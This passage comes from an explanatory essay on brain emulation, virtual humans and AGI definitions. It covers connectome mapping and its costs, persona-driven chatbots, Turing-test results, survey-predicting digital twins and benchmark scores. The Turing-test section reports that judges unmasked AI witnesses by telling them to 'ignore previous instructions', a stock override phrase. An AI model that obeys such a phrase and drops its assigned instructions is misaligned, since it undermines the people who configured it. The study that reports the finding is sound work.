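Eon could answer part of the criticism by repeating the demonstration with a shuffled connectome, a control that its technical account does not report. Shiu's earlier shuffling test suggests that a fly with shuffled wiring would rarely eat when it found sugar, so the real wiring probably helps determine when the fly feeds. Shuffling the connectome would probably make little difference to the fly's walking.

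The critics include people who want emulation to succeed. The Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body that can already balance and walk can turn even badly timed brain signals into tidy steps, hiding the brain model's errors. The foundation would test an emulation by comparing activity inside the model with activity in a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

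Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees. Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that, by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so is any brain model that uses anatomical data. Shiu himself told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Those terms are more accurate than "upload", because although the wiring came from one particular fly, nobody has shown that any of her memories or habits came with it. Andregg also acknowledges that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories.

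### Fish, mice and human-scale simulations

The zebrafish larva is a good animal for recording brain activity and mapping the wiring in the same individual, because it is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons. One team recorded more than 70,000 of them in a single fish for two hours while showing it moving patterns and flashes of light, and is now mapping that fish's wiring. A model trained on the recordings can predict the fish's brain activity only a short way ahead. Training it first on two other fish did not help, although Zanichelli and colleagues warn against reading much into one attempt.

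The mouse is the closest of these animals to humans, and researchers have mapped only a tiny part of its brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. It then sliced and photographed a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, producing more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. The reconstruction, published in 2025, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The cube makes up about 0.2% of the mouse's brain, so a model of it would lack most of the signals that normally arrive from elsewhere. Researchers now aim to map ten cubic millimetres.

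Some simulations contain far more neurons than any brain map. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). According to Asimov Press, the model ran at 1/120 of real speed and simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would have taken about ten hours.

The Fudan team had no human connectome, so it estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own researchers. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, let alone synapses, so the wiring at that level was guesswork. The team also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain, and at the time of Zanichelli's report only 104 of its neurons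 had been fully proofread.

Models of the mouse brain have mostly been smaller and more detailed, such as one of about 50,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex. Processing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating the whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a simulation with simple neurons needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one modern GPU can manage. But it also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest GPU they mention has 0.288 terabytes. Engineers must therefore split the simulation across several chips, and the links between the chips become the bottleneck.

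### Why recording lags behind mapping

No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling individual neurons apart. The best recordings cover about 80% of the zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons. These recordings mostly use calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow as they become active, but the glow changes too slowly to show every spike. Newer dyes respond directly to voltage. One group has used them to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons 200 times a second, but only in one zebrafish.

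The largest recording of neural activity in a mouse covers about a million neurons, or just over 1% of the brain, at two images a second. Recording deeper in the brain is difficult because tissue scatters light and the animal has to stay alive. Mapping is easier to scale up because it uses dead tissue, which can be stored for years until more microscopes are available. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete maps of mammal brains long before complete recordings, which they think may never be made.

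They hope that their proposed studies of worms, fish and flies will also reveal rules for inferring function from structure, which modellers could then apply to a mapped mouse or human brain. This is sensible, but it depends on the rules holding across species. Many worm neurons signal through gradual voltage changes, where mammal neurons use spikes, so at least some findings from the worm will not transfer. Even for the fly, Zeleznikow-Johnston expects years of measuring one cell type after another before anyone can claim an upload.

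### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. By its estimate, as reported in an Asimov Press essay, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. According to the essay, three new techniques could reduce this to about $100 million and five years.

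The first technique is expansion microscopy, in which a polymer stretches the brain to 20 times its normal size. A nerve fibre 50 nanometres wide becomes a micrometre wide, so the project no longer needs slow electron microscopes for every slice. Researchers have already used strong expansion to trace dense tissue in pieces of mouse cortex.

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, developed the second technique, protein barcodes. Each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins, and coloured antibodies stick to them, so neighbouring neurons show up in different colours. A similar system in flies, called Bitbow, shows how quickly the combinations multiply. It can place five fluorescent proteins in any of three parts of the cell, which gives 15 markers that are each either present or absent:

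2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible barcodes

If a fibre disappears in a damaged slice, software can look for the same barcode on the other side of the gap. Without barcodes, someone has to judge from shape alone which fragments belong together.

The third is PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that traces neurons and corrects many of its own mistakes. Asimov Press puts its speed at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. A mouse brain is about 450 cubic millimetres, so tracing one at that rate would take 6.7 million hours. About 150 copies running day and night could finish in five years, which would be cheap if the hours are computer time. If a person has to supervise every hour, wages at $20 an hour would total $134 million, more than the whole budget.

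The price per neuron shows how ambitious the claim is. Wellcome's estimate is equivalent to roughly $100 to $300 per neuron, and the new estimate to $1.43. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, but it would have to fall another seventyfold to reach $1.43. They also say that the latest software has made proofreading about as cheap as imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain at Wellcome's imaging prices, the total would be $400 million to $600 million. That is far below Wellcome's figure, and easier to believe than $100 million because it doesn't also require cheaper imaging.

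### From a mouse to a human brain

Suppose the $100 million estimate is right. The simplest way to price a human map is to multiply by the number of neurons:

86 billion ÷ 70 million ≈ 1,230
$100 million × 1,230 ≈ $123 billion

Multiplying by volume gives a different answer. A human brain occupies about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain about 440 cubic millimetres, in the middle of Zanichelli's range:

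1,200,000 ÷ 440 ≈ 2,730
$100 million × 2,730 ≈ $273 billion

The second figure is more than double the first because human brains have over twice as much tissue per neuron. Volume is probably the better guide, since microscopes also have to image the tissue between the cell bodies, which contains most of the wiring. Based on Wellcome's estimate for the mouse, even the cheaper method gives a total of about $9 trillion to $26 trillion.

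These sums could be much too high. They rest on the assumption that the cost of mapping rises in proportion to brain size, but part of the mouse budget would pay for developing software and training staff, which a human project would not have to repeat a thousand times. Prices may also keep falling. Fly researchers cut the proofreading time per neuron about 35-fold within a few years, and new compression methods can shrink the image files by a factor of up to 128.

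These estimates could also be too low. Human nerve fibres run much further than a mouse's, so software has more chances to lose each one or join it to the wrong cell. A human brain expanded to 20 times its normal size in every direction would fill about 9,600 litres, and it would have to swell evenly. The raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least two thousand times as much as those of a mouse brain. Barcodes are a particular problem for uploading, because neurons have to make the marker proteins while they are alive. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory mouse, but Helen Marsh would need the treatment throughout her brain before she died. Without it, each neuron in her map would need more proofreading than one in the mouse's.

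The estimate for a human map rises in proportion to the cost of the mouse map. If the mouse map turns out to cost $500 million, the human one would cost $615 billion when scaled by neuron count, or nearly $1.4 trillion when scaled by brain volume. Those figures cover only the map. Working out how Helen's neurons respond to their inputs would cost extra, as would testing and running the model, and nobody can estimate the cost of working out those responses until someone knows how to do it.

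## Synthetic virtual humans as people copied from no brain

A virtual human can be built without scanning a brain, so its makers don't need the microscopes and proofreading that scanning requires. They still have to decide which aspects of a human to reproduce. The term has no settled definition. It can cover a brain model assembled from average data, an artificial character with a face and a voice, or a simulated person who answers questions as real people would.

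A generic brain model follows the anatomy of a species without copying any one animal. The best-known example comes from the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005. In 2015 his team published a model of a small piece of young rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. The team had recorded the shapes and electrical behaviour of cells from many rats. Software then placed model cells in realistic proportions and connected them by rules that reproduced the average wiring. The Fudan simulation is also generic at the level of synapses, although its larger-scale wiring came from one researcher's brain scan.

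David Burden and Maggi Savin-Baden's book *Virtual Humans* (2019) is about artificial characters that look, speak and behave like people. One of them, Tom the barman, can work without any model of a brain and can give any answer that suits a barman. Simulated people for research often have no brain model, face or voice. A political scientist uses simulated voters to learn how real voters would answer a question, so a charming one that gives wrong answers is useless to her.

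### How a character like Tom works

Tom's main component is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict what comes next in text written by millions of people. It provides his grammar, general knowledge and sense of how people talk. Because the model can imitate many of those writers, it has no fixed character of its own. The studio gives it one by writing a persona, usually a page of instructions about who Tom is and how he speaks.

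The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Tom also needs a memory to recognise a regular customer. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes one solution. Its characters live in a simulated town called Smallville, and each keeps a "memory stream", a written record of what it has seen and done. When something happens, software finds the relevant entries and gives them to the language model. The characters also write down plans and draw general conclusions from their memories. In a test, 100 people compared interview answers from versions of the same character with different parts of the system missing, along with answers a human had written for it. The questions included what the character would be doing at 10 the next morning and how it would react to its breakfast burning. The answers were less believable when the character could not form plans or conclusions.

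One program turns the customer's speech into text, and another reads Tom's reply aloud. This now works well enough for long conversations. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults aloud, for about two hours each on average.

Finally, animation software moves Tom's lips in time with his voice and gives him gestures and expressions. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues quote researchers who claimed in 2021 that virtual humans already "appear indistinguishable from real humans". A realistic body makes Tom better company but adds little to what he knows, so if he describes the smell of the bar, he is still drawing on other people's descriptions of bars.

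### Passing for human in conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test covers only Tom's conversation, not his face or voice. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each judge chatted with the person and the machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. They analysed 1,023 games.

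The study tested two recent language models with and without a detailed persona, and compared them with the older model GPT-4o and with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. If judges were guessing, every machine, including ELIZA, would win about half its games.

| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 38% |
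| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang and rarely wrote more than five words. He knew little and didn't pretend otherwise. The software delayed his replies to imitate reading, thinking and typing, so a message of 30 characters took about 11 seconds. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, then tested it on new participants.

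Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is a strong result. They would pick a perfect imitation of a typical participant about half the time, so the higher score suggests that the model differed from real people in ways that judges noticed and misread, not that it was more human than they were. Some judges also took ELIZA for human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

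The test also required little intelligence from the machines. Most judges made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Tom has a harder job than any of these machines because he has to stay consistent from week to week. The median game lasted only eight messages, and no witness had to remember an invented hometown the following week.

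### Predicting a person's answers

Park and colleagues instead wanted simulations whose answers matched those of particular people. Their AI interviewer asked each participant for their life story and their views on social issues. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, as well as a personality questionnaire and several experiments. They repeated the main measures two weeks later.

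The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 language model from Anthropic. The researchers gave it what a participant had said and told it to answer 150 GSS questions as that person would. They withheld the participant's own answers and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The right-hand column below shows each score divided by the 79.5% that people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

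| Method | Answers that matched the person's | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| An open model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
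| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which was a ratio of the kind in the last column. Such ratios are flattering, because a method that knows nothing about anyone can reach 75% by giving the most common answer every time. It is more informative to ask how far a simulation gets from that baseline towards the person's own consistency. For the simulation that used both the interview and the surveys:

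(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

By the same calculation, the interview alone gets halfway, and demographic details get only 5% of the way. So a two-hour interview reveals a good deal about a person's answers that age, sex, race and politics do not.

Much of this gain seems to come from ordinary inference. In their interviews, participants directly answered about one in ten of the scored questions and gave clues to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. How participants speak matters less, since a bullet-point summary of the interview still produced 68.7% accuracy.

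The simulations predicted people's choices poorly when money was at stake. In five economic games played for real payments, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, the most detailed simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices varied by 0.21 between sessions. Park and colleagues attribute the problem to "hyper-rationality", a tendency to choose whatever earns the most. Telling the model more about a person did not reduce it. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) reports a similar failure in a game where two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money. Each player receives the amount requested, plus a bonus of 20 for requesting exactly one unit less than the other, so the best request depends on how many steps ahead the opponent thinks.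 Nearly all the advanced methods in the study failed to reproduce the spread of human requests.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulations of real individuals, called digital twins, can handle a wider range of questions. It used the dataset from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Peng's team invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. The team gave each person's earlier answers to GPT-4.1, a language model, and had it answer the new questions on that person's behalf.

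They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If Helen Marsh answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether the twins differ from one another as the people do.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
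|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic details barely improved the twins' accuracy. It did improve the correlation, but Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

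Park and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on their own participants and got the opposite result. Their richest simulations matched the person's answers 73% of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64% of the time. Better language models may explain part of the difference, but Peng's team tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none clearly improved on GPT-4.1. The choice of questions probably matters more. Park's richest simulations were given a person's answers to some GSS questions when predicting others, whereas Peng's twins were tested on new studies about unfamiliar topics. Running Park's simulations through Peng's 19 studies would help settle the matter.

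For social scientists, the practical question is whether twins can reduce the number of real people they need to survey. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that a twin has to predict enough of the variation between people to justify its cost. By a standard formula, using the twins' answers to correct for chance differences in a sample can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most the square of the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones. A correlation of 0.20 allows a reduction of at most 4%, so 96 people plus their twins would at best give as precise an estimate as 100 people alone. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, which is expensive if it only reduces the sample by four people. The expense might be easier to justify if researchers could reuse the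 same twins for many closely related questions.

Another approach predicts how groups, rather than individuals, will answer survey questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model that uses no interviews or individual records and is small enough to run on a laptop. Its error is the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the real split to match the prediction. On held-out questions from kinds of survey the model had trained on, the error was 4.5%, against 5.6% when using the national figure, a difference of about one respondent in a hundred. The model was better at predicting which way groups differ, getting the direction right 84.3% of the time, against 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, however, the general-purpose Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate, with an error of 3.3% against the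 model's 4.7%.

### Centaur and the prediction of choices

Many psychology experiments record people's choices, such as which of two slot machines they play next, rather than the self-descriptions that surveys collect. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 160 such experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices, and called the result Centaur.

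They tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice the person actually made:

score = −ln(probability of the actual choice), averaged over all choices

Centaur's average score was 0.44, which converts back to a probability of about 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%), and a set of specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (about 57%). The gain on any single choice is modest, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison.

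A model that sees a person's last 50 choices could predict the next one well by continuing the pattern. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play whole games on its own. In one slot-machine task it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. They also tested Centaur on experiments missing from its training data. It had trained on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still predicted people's choices well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. In a task with a third slot machine, it scored 0.42 against the specialised model's 0.98, where lower is better.

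Centaur did less impressively on logical reasoning, which the team had left out of the training data. It scored 1.65 on questions adapted from the American law school admission test, better than Llama's 1.92 (lower is better). But if the questions kept the test's usual five options, a model that gave each option an equal chance would score ln 5, or about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Critics accept that Centaur predicts many human choices but dispute what this reveals about the mind. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it has a fundamental problem understanding instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they think Centaur does not base its choices on what the questions mean. If they are right, changing a few words in the prompt so that a person would make the opposite choice might barely affect Centaur's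 prediction. The magic carpet test doesn't rule this out, because it changed the story but kept the game's structure.

Centaur also fails in ways that people don't. *Science* (2025) reported complaints that it remembers far too many digits and reacts with superhuman speed. Binz and colleagues found that its internal activity predicted brain scans better after training on human choices. This is some evidence from inside the model, but two systems can carry related information and process it quite differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing behaviour is a sign of human mechanisms. Centaur's training also did not make it good at imitating individuals. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on it performed worse than those that used GPT-4.1.

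### What a virtual human can teach about real ones

Some researchers want to use virtual humans much as biologists use mice. They would build one according to a theory of the mind, see how it behaves, and draw conclusions about people. Kugele and colleagues argue that this method can't yet be justified. Biologists can at least point to the ancestry mice share with humans, which virtual humans lack. Even with that shared ancestry, fewer than 8% of promising cancer treatments from animal studies have led to successful treatments for people.

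In their view, anyone who uses the method must defend five claims about how virtual humans correspond to real ones. A virtual human would have to choose its actions by mechanisms like ours. Its body and surroundings would have to resemble ours. The evolution and personal experience that shaped its habits would also have to be similar. It would need to live among others in a culture. Finally, it would need institutions such as courts and laboratories, because people do much of their thinking with their help. A judge, for example, relies on statutes, precedents and a jury, so simulating only her brain would leave out part of how she decides a case.

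Kugele and colleagues illustrate the claim about mechanisms with a pocket watch and a digital imitation of it. As with the grandfather clock, the imitation can produce the same output through a different mechanism.

Kugele and colleagues expected a machine to pass the Turing test eventually and warned that this would not show it had a humanlike mind. Jones and Bergen's experiment supports that warning. Instructions about age, slang and punctuation doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing the network, so the improvement did not come from a more humanlike mechanism.

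The survey results are harder to reconcile with Kugele and colleagues' prediction that attempts to generalise from virtual to real humans are likely to fail. Park's simulations have no bodies, childhoods or jobs, yet their accuracy is two-thirds of the way from that of always guessing the most common answer to that of people repeating their own answers. The simulations also predicted which of five published experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes, although the simulated effects were almost five times as large as the real ones. This is probably because language models learn from text by people who do have bodies, childhoods and jobs. Some of the correspondence that Kugele and colleagues ask for may reach the models through that text.

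Researchers can also trust a simulation's predictions without defending all five claims, by comparing its answers with those of real people and using it only for similar questions. People use weather forecasts and credit scores this way. Kugele and colleagues therefore ask for too much if the aim is only to predict answers to familiar kinds of question. Their demand is more reasonable if the aim is to explain behaviour, or to predict it in situations where nobody has compared the simulation with real people.

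Peng and colleagues provide an example of the danger. People tend to stick with a preselected option, a habit known as the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. The language model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment. A researcher who tested only that version would have concluded that the twins shared a human weakness, when they may just have been reproducing the published result.

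Kugele and colleagues also warned that models built from psychological data would mostly reflect educated people in rich Western countries. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. But this bias may be easier to fix than the others. In Park's study, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 percentage points when the models were given demographic details and 2.7 when they were given interviews and surveys. The smaller gap is no larger than the gap between those groups in how consistently people answered.

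### Replicas of named people

Martine Rothblatt's mindclones would go further than digital twins and replace the person in conversation. Software would create a conscious copy of someone from their "mindfile", Rothblatt's term for their emails, photographs, videos, posts and other records. Less ambitious versions already exist. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda released a chatbot based on the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died the year before. Several companies now offer to imitate dead relatives.

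A replica of Helen, like an upload, would be meant to reproduce a particular person, but it would be a virtual human because its makers copy nothing from her brain. They have only her records, and a language model fills the gaps with what a person like her would probably say.

Park's results give some idea of how large those gaps are. The interviews offered no direct answer or clue for about half the survey questions, so the model had to rely on general knowledge. That can work for opinions, which people with similar lives often share, but it is much less useful for memories. Knowing that Helen is a piano teacher of a certain age doesn't reveal what her mother cooked on Sundays.

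A mindfile of the kind Rothblatt describes may contain decades of material, whereas Park and colleagues had two-hour interviews. The extra material would help with memories, because each letter may record an event that appears nowhere else. It may help less with opinions, since accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview. Even a complete recording of Helen's life would contain only what she said and did. If she had thought about an old quarrel every day for forty years but never mentioned it, the recording would not show that.

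Even if the records were so rich that the replica always answered as Helen would have, it would be a simulation and not an emulation. Her family might not care about the difference, but Helen would have more reason to care if she hoped to survive as the copy. Even psychological accounts of survival usually require the copy to have her memories, not just guess them correctly.

Today's replicas are also likely to differ from their originals in predictable ways. Peng's digital twins were more trusting than the people they represented, seemed more inclined to give socially acceptable answers, and knew too much on factual questions. A replica of a suspicious uncle who was bad with money might therefore be more trusting than he was and know more about bank charges. Some of his relatives would welcome the added trust, and they could easily fail to notice the extra knowledge.

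A replica of a dead person is particularly hard to check, because Park's benchmark depends on asking the same person again. As with an upload, relatives can test only what they already know, and they may forgive mistakes because they want it to work. A company could test the replica better while the customer is alive, by keeping some of her letters out of the mindfile and asking both her and the replica about the events in them. It should also ask the replica about things she has forgotten or never knew, to see whether it makes up an answer.

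## Human-level AGI as ability without human likeness

A replica of someone's uncle is defective if it knows more about bank charges than he does. The same knowledge would be welcome in an AGI, because the goal is ability, which need not match any particular person's.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for machines that rivalled the human brain in complexity and speed as well as in usefulness. The Google DeepMind team keeps only usefulness in its own definition. Because language models work despite being only loosely based on the brain and not needing to learn as people do, the team concludes that AGI doesn't need brainlike processes. Its definition also doesn't require consciousness or a robot body, although a body would make a system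 more general.

A machine could therefore reach human level without being humanlike. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), Goertzel, who planned the artificial baby, finds it plausible that the first human-level AI will be a brain emulation, but also plausible that it will be an AI unlike a human, operating in a virtual world. The less a mind resembles ours, though, the harder it is to say what level it has reached. If a machine beats an educated adult at seven abilities out of ten and loses at three, it is neither above nor below the adult overall. Ranking them requires deciding how much arithmetic makes up for a poor memory, and there is no natural way to weigh one against the other. Definitions of AGI differ largely in how they weigh such abilities.

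### Four definitions

Morris and colleagues grade a system's generality as either narrow or general, and its performance on five levels.

| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
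| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Narrow systems can reach any level. AlphaGo is at the Virtuoso level, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at the Superhuman level. In September 2023 the team rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because they were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks. The team thinks Competent AGI best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

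The percentiles compare a machine only with people who have the skill in question, so its French has to match the median French speaker's. This makes "Competent" a higher bar than it sounds. If the tasks include professional work, Helen Marsh falls well short of the median tax accountant and the median Japanese translator, and probably no one is competent at most of the tasks. *From AGI to ASI* sets a lower bar because it compares machines with the median person.

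Morris and colleagues do not specify what share of the tasks a system has to pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. A general system must also learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find the choice between "narrow" and "general" too crude and propose five levels of generality instead.

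*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of intelligence-test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
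|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
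| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total score can hide a serious defect, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Taken literally, that comparison is a reason to use the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero.

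Some of the tests also reward human likeness. One measures whether a machine's voice sounds natural rather than robotic. A deaf mathematician, or a machine that did excellent work entirely in writing, could lose a tenth of the points without being any less intelligent in the ordinary sense.

The two teams seem to disagree about workarounds. A language model can appear to remember last week if its makers paste a record of last week into its input, as Tom's studio does. Hendrycks and colleagues call such tricks "capability contortions" and argue that long inputs need a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so for them a memory kept in a file, like a person's diary, should count if it works. If the file stops working on long jobs, the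 system lacks the ability on either view.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey report, sets a much harder standard. An AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by how people performed in 2025. No human could pass, because nobody is a leading tax lawyer, translator and statistician at once. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this kind of standard, which measures a machine against the pooled skills of a workforce.

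The institute also requires the system to be on sale and to cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. If an accountant earns $40 an hour, a machine that does the same work for $300 an hour fails. It would pass once the price fell to $200, even if it had become no more capable. Morris and colleagues would count the machine as soon as someone showed it could do the work.

The easiest of the four definitions comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A typical college-educated person should find all the criteria easy. One is to pass a Turing test at the level needed to win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. A single system has to meet every criterion, so developers can't bundle several specialised programs together. One user commenting on a related Manifold prediction market, *Will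 we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, cited that rule and another criterion, the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, as reasons for betting against it. A confident, credible statement from the developers can settle the Metaculus question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

Metaculus has a harder question too, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies. It requires a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and participants can send images and audio. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, points out that the question's robotics requirement may be harder to meet than the demands of remote office work. But a system could meet every requirement and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of them tests long projects or new scientific ideas.

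The accounting firm's office system shows how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose it outperforms the median practitioner at desk work in every profession but reaches the top tenth in only half of them. It learns a new task by saving notes to a file that it rereads every morning, and nobody has asked it to play a video game.

| Definition | Is the office system AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | Probably | It beats the median skilled adult at most tasks, if saved notes count as learning |
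| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It scores at most 90 if graders refuse to count the notes as memory |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | It misses the 90th percentile in half the occupations |
| Metaculus, weaker question | Not yet | It has not shown that it can play the game |

A sociable model that was good at exams and video games could get the opposite results, satisfying the weaker Metaculus question but being useless at the accounting firm.

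### What current systems can do

Much of the recent argument concerns ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. A system has to explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan its moves without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The test therefore measures the ability to learn something new, which Morris and colleagues consider essential to generality.

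GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses (software that connects a model to a test). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% on a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

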